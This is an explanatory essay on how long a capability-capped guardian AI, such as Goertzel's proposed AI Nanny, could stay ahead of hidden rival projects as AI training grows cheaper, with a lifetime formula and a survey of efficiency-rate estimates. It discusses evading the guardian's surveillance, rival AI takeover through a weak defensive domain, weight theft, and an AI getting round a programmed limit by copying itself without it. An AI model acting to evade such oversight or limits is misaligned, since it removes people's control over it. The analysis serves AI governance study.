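# How long a capability-capped guardian AI can stay ahead as AI becomes cheaper to train

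## What a capability-capped guardian is and why it might be overtaken

A guardian AI is an AI system whose task is to stop dangerous AI projects and which has the means to watch for them and intervene. Some proposals would place a capability cap on it, a fixed upper limit on how capable it may become, in the hope that people can control a system that does not keep improving. Meanwhile, developers elsewhere keep learning to build capable AI with less computation, so a project that once filled a large data centre may later fit into a small, inconspicuous one. Eventually a rival may become so capable that people can no longer rely on the guardian. The cap's lifetime is the time from when the cap is fixed until that point.

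### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The idea goes back to *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, a 2011 essay in H+ Magazine by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He expected technology to become extremely dangerous before anyone knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably respect human values. As a stopgap, he suggested a mildly superhuman AI that would keep the planet under control while people worked on that problem.

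An academic version appeared the next year in a symposium on the philosopher David Chalmers's work on the singularity, a hypothetical runaway process in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers had argued that AI far beyond the human level would arrive within centuries unless some "defeater" prevented it. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the symposium, Chalmers explains that defeaters include catastrophes, resource shortages, and motivational defeaters, where people or machines decide against building successors. Goertzel (2012) offered the Nanny as a plausible motivational defeater in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*.

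The 2011 sketch begins with general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. The Nanny would draw on powerful surveillance systems around the world, online and physical, and would command a massive force of robots. It would pick its actions by calculating which of them best served an explicit set of goals. Those goals include

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
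- a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance.

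It would also have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions.

The Nanny's design inhibits only rapid self-modification, so it might allow slow growth over two centuries, which a strict cap would rule out. Goertzel acknowledges that the Nanny could not make itself dramatically more intelligent, and calls this a drawback to accept temporarily.

The main reason to cap a guardian's capability is to keep it under human control. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommend that the early stages of an AI's self-improvement go slowly and with a great deal of human involvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.) Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) give the reasoning in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, where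 they say that humans will find an AI harder to control the further it surpasses them. They doubt that a programmed limit would hold by itself, since an AI might get round it by building a copy of itself without the restriction, but they think such limits could help with less sophisticated systems. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, as summarised on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, suggest that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI, in which case the stopgap saves little work.

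Those objections concern whether anyone could build a safe guardian. Even a guardian that worked as intended could fall behind, for reasons that appear in Goertzel's case for building one.

### The five premises

Goertzel rests the proposal on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even for those who would like to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups become able to do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
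3. As technology advances, humans increasingly lack the ability to monitor its development worldwide and to forestall radically dangerous events.
4. Building an AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than building something with a predictably high probability of launching a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on the development of new technologies is undesirable.

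He regards the first four as empirical claims, likely but uncertain, and the fifth as a value judgement.

The second premise, that the means of doing harm keep getting cheaper, is much of the case for having a guardian. But if it holds, the means of building an AI that can evade or defeat the guardian presumably get cheaper too. Over time, more groups would be able to approach the guardian's fixed level, and the new ones would tend to be smaller and harder to find. The first premise gives no reason to expect this trend to stop by itself. Goertzel wrote the third premise about human monitors, but it also applies to a capped guardian, whose abilities stay fixed while what it watches advances. The guardian starts from a much better position than human inspectors do, but its ability to monitor will later decline in the same way.

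A rival also does not have to match the guardian to be dangerous. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a more recent conversation with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Goertzel, who now argues for faster and decentralised AI development, said that even subhuman AI could kill everybody. His example was faulty code with access to a military's most powerful weapons. A guardian may therefore stop being adequate while its rivals are still some way below its own level, depending on what a rival can do before anyone stops it.

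### The room full of chimps

Goertzel considered a similar objection, that if someone created a technology smarter than the Nanny, the Nanny might not recognise it and stop it in time. He replied that the Nanny is assumed to be significantly smarter than people, and asked the reader to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

The reply is partly right. A supervisor only needs to notice the project while its builders are still at work, not understand a finished machine smarter than itself, and a large advantage over the builders should help with that. But the comparison with chimps works only while the gap stays wide and the supervisor can watch all the builders. Unlike chimps, AI researchers pass on better methods from year to year, many of them published, until a few people can do what once took hundreds.

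They also have AI to help them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how AI companies already use AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. It argues that if AI automated AI research itself, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably. The guardian's lead should therefore be measured against people using the best tools they can get. That lead is smaller than its lead over people alone, and it can shrink even if human intelligence stays the same.

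Goertzel himself allows for this failure elsewhere in the essay. The theorist Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this applies to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone "managed to sneak past its defenses" and build some.

The guardian could try to keep its lead by holding every other AI well below its own level, and its mandate to prevent threatening technologies seems to give it the authority. But with its own capabilities capped, the range of threatening technologies would widen over time. A better training method, for example, is useful for medicine and commerce but also brings a small group closer to the guardian's level. The guardian would therefore have to suppress more and more ordinary research for as long as it remained in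 charge. Doing so would conflict with the fifth premise, and perhaps with the inhibition on acting where a strong majority would object. It would also conflict with the Nanny's mandate to help abolish scarcity, which explicitly covers computers.

Goertzel addresses this by ending the restraint after 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems are still unsolved by then, people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If someone solved them after 20 years, everybody would still wait the remaining 180. Whether 200 years counts as a "very long term constraint" is a matter of judgment, though it is a long time in computing. The 2012 article also includes a version meant to prevent the singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise.

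### Turchin's AI police

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, whose latest references date from 2018, describes a variant with less general intelligence. Turchin thinks Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He proposes replacing it with narrow AI, systems that excel at particular tasks and draw their power from large amounts of data and other resources. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses such systems to gain a decisive advantage over every other state. It then sets up a global "AI police" to identify anyone doing unauthorised research on advanced AI, with monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of such work. Turchin calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and says he does not recommend it.

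He is much less confident than Goertzel about how long a lead would last. He writes that any decisive advantage from narrow AI would be temporary and might last no more than one year. That figure is for one state's lead over others before the police are in place, not for how long the police could do their job afterwards. He offers no calculation for it, and neither does Goertzel for the 200 years.

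Turchin argues that a world government that declined to adopt more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that adopted it would face the problem of control again. The overseers of a capped guardian face the same choice whenever its cap begins to look too low. Turchin adds that a state may hold a decisive advantage without knowing it, because rivals keep their capabilities vague, and he concludes that superiority in surveillance has to come first. A guardian's overseers could likewise misjudge how much of its lead remains, because their estimate would leave out any project that neither the guardian nor the authorities had located.

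### Measuring the lead in computation

Comparisons with apes and people are no use for calculation, so the usual substitute is the amount of computation that goes into an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

A modern AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference compute is the number of operations needed each time someone uses the trained model.

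For large language models a common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI data centres, performs something like 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 5,000 of them would take about five weeks. Inference costs about 2 × N operations per token, here 2 × 10¹¹. At that rate the finished model could produce some 30 trillion tokens before running it had used as much computation as creating it.

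An efficiency gain is a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, and it can come from algorithms or data. Some model designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which cuts the number of operations per token. Better training procedures help the model learn more from each step. Developers can also remove duplicates and junk from the data, or write better examples, so that the model learns as much from fewer tokens. If such changes together cut the compute needed to a tenth, the five-week run in the example needs 500 chips instead of 5,000. Better chips make each operation faster or cheaper but don't change the number of operations, so an estimate of a rival's prospects has to count chip improvements and efficiency gains separately.

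Efficiency gains let more actors reach a given capability, and they let actors with large computers go beyond it. A capped guardian cannot use these gains to become more capable. At most, cheaper inference would let its operators run more copies of it for the same money.

Efficiency gains also weaken one of the better arguments for expecting a guardian to find its rivals. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. Goertzel and Pitt are less hopeful, pointing out that foreign states can observe the physical effects of nuclear tests from a distance, whereas a country that broke an international ban on AGI would be much harder to catch. Each efficiency gain shrinks the investment that might reveal a project, so which view is closer to the truth depends partly on the date.

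Almost nobody has measured this for a guardian. The usable numbers come mostly from studies of efficiency trends and from proposals to limit training compute by treaty, where the concern is how long a legal ceiling on FLOP keeps a dangerous capability out of reach. Applying these numbers to a guardian requires the further assumption that a training run of a given size corresponds to a definite ability to escape or defeat the guardian.

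Judging a cap then means choosing a rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls, estimating how much compute a hidden project could gather, and using both to calculate how many years the project would take to get too close to the guardian. If that is too few years, someone has to decide whether to restrict algorithmic research as well, and how to check that any restriction works.

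## How cheaper training erodes a fixed lead

Cheaper training helps the developers in front as well as those behind them, so falling costs do not by themselves let a small project overtake a large one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of this, which builds on an analysis of training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). Neither paper discusses a guardian, but the model helps show what a guardian loses when its designers cap it.

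### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware prices determine how many operations b the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance p those operations produce. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on test data.

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the operations needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, those rates together imply about a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the actual 200-fold fall, with most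 of the reduction coming from algorithms.

Such progress lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The developer with the largest budget gets there first. As training becomes cheaper, a mid-sized company can train such a model, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest developer has moved well beyond that level, because cheaper training also lets it train a better model with the same budget.

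This version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and people can only use models they have trained themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The largest developers also widen their lead by keeping some of their best methods private.

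The Chinese company DeepSeek became a well-known example of the access effect in early 2025. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, which matched GPT-4 on standard tests. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* describes this as roughly on trend, since a final run for a model of GPT-4's level should by then have cost about $3 million. But American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use the same discoveries to train still more powerful models, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

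The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy. Sometimes the ceiling is practical, as with a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a few fixed commands. In either case, smaller developers catch up because cheaper training still helps them reach the ceiling (the access effect) when it does little to improve the leaders' results (the performance effect). Diminishing returns can also shrink the lead, but less.

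### A ceiling that binds only the guardian

A capability cap acts as such a ceiling: the guardian gives up the performance effect while its rivals keep the access effect.

The guardian is in a worse position than a market leader whose task has a natural limit on performance. In digit recognition, for example, no system can exceed 100% accuracy, so a rival can at most tie with the leader. A capability cap limits only the guardian, so a rival that reaches the same level can keep improving and overtake it.

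*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could use control over chips to regulate AI, argues that the damage from efficiency gains depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from a few large developers as long as extra compute improves performance. Regulators can watch those developers and might also use their models for defence. But a guardian that holds every other AI below its own level also holds back the large, law-abiding developers who would otherwise have stayed ahead of a hidden project. If the project then passes the cap, there may be no friendlier and more capable system to turn to.

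Treaties that limit training compute face a similar problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, a treaty's threshold has to fall with it, and eventually developers can train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, controlling AI by limiting compute would probably become infeasible.

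### The lifetime formula

The model gives a simple estimate of how long the capped guardian stays ahead. Let C be the training compute a rival would need to match the guardian on the day the cap takes effect, and K the training compute the rival can use that day. Each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g, the yearly efficiency factor, and the rival's own compute grows by a factor of h, where h = 1 means no growth.

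After t years, matching the guardian takes C / gᵗ operations, and the rival has K × hᵗ. The rival reaches parity when the two are equal:

K × hᵗ = C / gᵗ

Multiplying both sides by gᵗ and dividing by K gives

(g × h)ᵗ = C / K

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the cap lifetime, T, on the provisional assumption that the guardian fails at parity:

T = ln(C/K) / (ln g + ln h)

Suppose a rival has a thousandth of the compute it needs (C/K = 1,000) and its compute does not grow. If g is 10, the shortfall drops to a factor of 100 after one year, 10 after two and 1 after three, so the cap lasts 3 years. If g is 3, the shortfall is still 37 after three years, and the cap lasts 6.3 years. Both rates are plausible. A newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

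If matching the guardian takes 5,000 H100 chips running for five weeks, this rival has five chips for the same five weeks. At g = 10, those five chips are enough after three years.

The lead's lifetime grows with the logarithm of its initial size, so making C/K ten times larger adds only one year at g = 10 and 2.1 years at g = 3, however large the lead already was. Growth in the rival's compute has the same effect as an equal improvement in algorithms, since only the product g × h matters. If chips double in performance every two years, a project that keeps upgrading its chips on a constant budget has an h of about 1.4. That shortens the lead's lifetime from 3 years to 2.6 at g = 10, and from 6.3 years to 4.8 at g = 3.

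### Failure before or after parity

Nothing guarantees that the guardian fails exactly when a rival matches it. To allow for this, let m be the fraction or multiple of the compute for parity at which people can no longer rely on the guardian. The formula becomes

T = ln(m × C/K) / (ln g + ln h)

With C/K = 1,000 and h = 1, it gives these lifetimes:

| Point of failure | g = 10 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
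| A tenth of the compute for parity (m = 0.1) | 2 years | 4.2 years |
| Parity (m = 1) | 3 years | 6.3 years |
| Ten times the compute for parity (m = 10) | 4 years | 8.4 years |

Military theory has a similar quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define a "ratio-for-success" as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give an attacker a chosen degree of success. If both sides invest in training compute, m is roughly the inverse of that ratio. Under an old rule of thumb, a ground force needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack to break through. Even if that rule carried over to AI, which nobody has shown, it would add only half a year at g = 10, or one year at g = 3.

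One reason the guardian might keep an advantage after a rival trains an equal model is that it could run many more copies. A hidden project that has only just trained such a model probably has few chips to run it on. In the example above, the guardian's operators would have 5,000 chips and the rival five, and better algorithms would not change that ratio if both sides could use them. Pilz and colleagues make this point about large developers near a performance ceiling, who could defend themselves with more copies or faster ones. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could deploy proportionally more "AI employees" even if Chinese models were as good.

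Extra copies of the guardian should help most with work that divides easily, such as watching thousands of data centres. They would help less against a rival whose plans none of the copies could understand. The rival can also keep improving after it matches the guardian's capability, so having more copies probably only delays the failure.

The guardian can also use its head start, the years before parity, to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before any rival can exploit them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society will need such preparations anyway, because limiting capabilities becomes less feasible as smaller groups learn to train advanced systems. It covers measures such as blocking dangerous uses, reducing the initial harm and limiting the harm that follows. Such work would raise m while the cap is in place.

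Control of infrastructure also matters, and Goertzel's Nanny would have its surveillance network and robots before the rival had either. In computer security, the research centre CSET thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do, since they can impose delays and friction on an intruder. It adds that this advantage is "far from guaranteed" and depends on AI doing the work reliably and on defenders keeping up with new attacks. A capped guardian would find it harder every year to keep up.

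The guardian may fail earlier because a defender has to protect many things, while an attacker can choose one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI could break the whole defence by winning in any single domain sufficient for a takeover. It adds that a defensive AI must obey the law while a hostile one need not. Goertzel's Nanny would be further handicapped by its inhibition against acting where a strong majority of people would object.

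Some fields may favour attack by a wide margin. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. A guardian also has to find a rival project and stop it before training finishes, which shortens the cap's lifetime by however long that takes. Even if a rival's early models are much weaker than the guardian, they might help their builders stay hidden for longer.

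*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* goes further, arguing that to defend indefinitely, a defensive AI needs at least every capability that an offensive AI would need to pose an existential threat. If so, a capped guardian's copies and infrastructure could delay its failure after rivals match its capabilities, but not prevent it. The post concedes that it is not obvious that both sides of such an unequal contest need the same capabilities.

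In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, more investment on both sides favours attack at first and defence later. For example, suppose a system has ten unknown flaws, attacker and defender search independently, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If each side finds two flaws, the attacker finds an average of 1.6 that the defender missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, but falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten.

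The good outcome requires the guardian to keep up with its rivals. If the guardian still finds five flaws while a rival goes from finding five to finding ten, the number of flaws the rival can use doubles from 2.5 to 5. Running more copies of the guardian would increase its search effort, but copies of the same model might keep missing the same flaws.

No single value of m will fit every kind of attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 other claims about its character. It concluded that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will help attackers or defenders. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues more generally that technologies have no fixed balance of their own between attack and defence, and that much depends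 on strategy and politics.

Since a rival can choose where to attack, the guardian's overseers should base m on the domain where the defence is weakest. This is a reason to plan for the guardian to fail before a rival reaches parity. The value 0.1 in the table is only an illustration, because nobody has measured m for a guardian.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats capability as a single quantity that rises with training compute, so it leaves out the danger from specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. If a dangerous specialised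 model needed only a thousandth of the compute required for parity, the rival in the worked example could train it on the day the cap took effect.

Capability also depends on inference compute, which neither C nor K includes. Current reasoning models perform better when they run for longer, so a rival could make up for a smaller training run by using more inference compute. Measured performance improves smoothly, but Pilz and colleagues warn that particular abilities may emerge abruptly. Overseers who watched a rival approach steadily might still get little warning of a dangerous new skill.

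The rate g may not stay constant. It could rise if someone found a new and much more efficient way of building AI, or if AI systems automated AI research, both of which Barnett considers. Suppose g is 3 for three years and then rises to 10. The shortfall of 1,000 falls to 37 in the first three years, and the rest takes about 1.6 years more, so the cap lasts 4.6 years instead of 6.3. Progress could also be slower than expected. The post from Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute for ever larger training runs may hold back software progress even if AI does the research. It also warns that an efficiency gain may be larger in big training runs than in small ones, in which case a rate measured on big runs would overstate the threat from a small project.

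Finally, the formula assumes that everyone has access to the gains. The largest developers now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, when OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail. Pilz and colleagues say that advances now spread mainly when employees change companies, though they also spread through leaks and independent discovery. If a hidden project is always two years behind the best methods, and its compute does not grow, the cap lasts two years longer than the formula gives.

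But a project may not have to train its own model from scratch. It could download a model whose parameters a developer has published, steal one, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Each of these can replace most of the compute in C, and a rival that stole the guardian's parameters would need only enough chips to run them.

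## Choosing the rate of efficiency gain

How long a cap lasts depends heavily on the yearly efficiency factor g, and published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. In the worked example, where the rival starts with a thousandth of the compute it needs, the cap lasts 6.3 years if g is 3 and 1.7 years if g is 60.

Researchers often give the same rate as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed falls by half:

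halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

The compute needed halves every 7.6 months if g is 3, every 3.6 months if g is 10, and every 2 months if g is 60.

Researchers can estimate g in two main ways. They can track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score over time, or they can fit a statistical model to data on compute, capability and time. Either way, they need each AI model's training compute, capability and release date. These data are scarce because developers often keep the compute secret and most tests soon become too easy to show differences between new models.

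### Following the cheapest model

A researcher can track the least training compute needed to reach a chosen test score. They list the AI models that reach that score in order of release, then plot each one that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The slope of a line through those points gives g.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests, and drew a separate line for each of twelve scores from 5 to 60. The median slope gives a g of 16. The mean slope, weighted by Scher's judgement of how informative each line is, gives 57, or roughly 60.

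Much of the gap between those two figures comes from a single trend line, the one for a score of 45. The compute needed to reach that score seems to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on less than seven months of data. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less, and Scher accepts that algorithms did not improve tenfold that week. Even without Grok 3, the line falls about 3,000-fold a year, so seven months is probably too short to measure a yearly rate. Leaving out this line lowers the weighted mean from 57 to about 25.

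The lines that cover more than two years are much flatter. Those for scores of 5, 15 and 20 give yearly factors of 16, 11 and 9. All three begin with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and was far more capable than the lower two scores required. That makes the starting point of those two lines too high and their slopes too steep, so 9 is probably the most reliable of the three.

The method is also more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates, because it uses the model with the least compute. A single underestimate can set the trend, while an overestimate usually matters only if it comes at the start of a line. An early version of the analysis gave a g of about 200, before Scher found mistakes in the compute figures for a couple of models.

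Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same method to check their main results. They divided models into ten overlapping bands of capability and found that the compute needed to reach a given band fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They call the method quite unreliable. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, that rate would mean a 5¹²-fold improvement in a year, or about 244 million-fold.

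### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model can draw on many more AI models than the few that set a record for cheapness. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the usual source for a g of about 3, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They judged each by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a standard collection of text. Loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) or more training data (D):

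L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. They model progress by letting each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, so a recent model is treated as larger than an older one with the same number of parameters. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if the effective number of parameters doubled every 24 months and the effective amount of data doubled every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

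"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This corresponds to a g of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI reports a later calculation with updated data that widens the interval for g to between 1.5 and 64.

The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers refine the model, for instance by teaching it to reason at length before it answers. Post-training has since become a major source of improvement, so a g of 3 is best treated as a historical estimate and is probably too low for recent years. Ho and colleagues (2024) found no strong evidence that progress sped up during the period they studied. Later studies give higher figures, but they also count different things, so the difference doesn't show how much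 progress has sped up.

The main method of Ho and colleagues (2025) replaces loss with a capability score. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale and assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k shows how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

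g = exp(Δb / k)

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta built by the same recipe, four from each of three LLaMA generations. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

Small errors in k cause large errors in g because k is in the exponent. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives a g of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a g of about 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed so much. Across the three generations, the 95% intervals for g range from 1 to 50.

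They also tried following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, which raised the estimate from 6 to 9. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20, with an interval from 7 to 40. Estimating k from all the models at once gave between 2.7 and 3.5, but this is too low because the method attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. The same dataset therefore gives central estimates from about 3 to 20, depending on the method.

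*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. At that rate, compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to explain the trend. It grew about fourfold a year, and better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

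Unlike the 2024 figure, this one includes post-training and concerns practical tasks instead of next-word prediction. Its 95% interval is wide, from 1.9 to 37, and two families are a small sample.

All these models may rest on mistaken assumptions. Compute and algorithms improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this could make its estimate much too high or too low, and according to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that the usual model ignores how much past progress has favoured large training runs over small ones.

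### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best available capabilities that comes from better algorithms, for a given amount of compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress, since it only requires finding later models that reached the same score and checking how much compute they took to train. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time. Researchers usually do this by training several small models with the old method and extrapolating.

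A guardian's designer mainly needs the catch-up rate, because the cap is a fixed capability level that the guardian has already reached. Frontier progress matters only after a rival passes that cap.

Catch-up may be the faster of the two, because latecomers know the goal is attainable and can train their models by distillation. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models they knew were distilled from their main estimate, but including them changes it only from 6 to 5. Scher sees no good reason to exclude them, since developers will use whatever models exist. That seems right for a guardian, because a hidden project would have no reason to avoid distillation.

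But catching up with a guardian could be slower than the measured rates suggest. Latecomers today can learn from the strong models that commercial developers sell access to. A guardian could remove that help by keeping its own outputs secret and holding all other AI well below its level. Nobody has studied catch-up under such conditions.

### The dispute over the fast estimates

After Scher published the analysis online, a critic commented that it greatly overstated progress. The critic first blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with less compute even without much real progress. When Scher repeated the calculation without either model, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44.

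The critic withdrew the claim that these two models drove the result, but still thought a drop from 57 to 44 was a lot for such a small change in the data. The critic preferred the median because outliers affect it less, and added that the slopes for individual scores varied enormously and some were absurd, which suggested to them that the method was unreliable. Scher answered that the spread was a reason to doubt any exact figure, but that most of the slopes were still well above 3.

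The critic next objected that newer models have an unfair advantage on the tests. Developers increasingly tune their models to score highly on well-known tests, and the questions and answers can end up in the training data. Scher accepted both points as important limitations.

Ho and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such tuning by comparing models' capability scores on tests that leading developers had publicised with their scores on tests that none of them had reported. Scores were 0.12 units higher on the publicised tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a k of 0.168, however, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling training compute. If an advantage of that size built up within a year, it would turn a true g of 5 into an apparent 10. If it built up over several years, it would inflate g much less.

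The most important disagreement for a guardian is about reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and so use more inference compute. The critic argues that training compute no longer reflects all the compute a capability requires, so comparing a reasoning model with an older one on training compute alone exaggerates the gain.

Scher's own example illustrates the problem. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, its Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold saving that corresponds to a g of about 47. But the newer model reasoned at length, generating about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, though, because the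 two models were close on a different set of tests before post-training, when neither had learned to reason in this way.

Scher thinks running costs matter little for catastrophic risk, because they are small compared with what many malicious groups could spend. In one study, AI wrote working cyberattacks at a cost of about $24 each. The critic agreed about tasks that models can already do, but expected running costs to matter for the hardest tasks.

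The critic's view probably fits a guardian better. Evading a worldwide surveillance system could take a lot of reasoning over a long period, and a hidden project may have few chips to run it on. A rate that counts only training compute could therefore make such a project seem closer to success than it is.

The two were close to agreement by the end. The critic agreed that a factor of 3 per year was too low for catch-up progress, and thought 16 to 26 was reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, for the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given test score.

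### Two forecasts for September 2026

Both also made a checkable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Both forecast the least training compute that any model would have used to reach a score of 65 within a year of that release.

| | Central forecast | 80% range | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
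| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| The critic | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13 |

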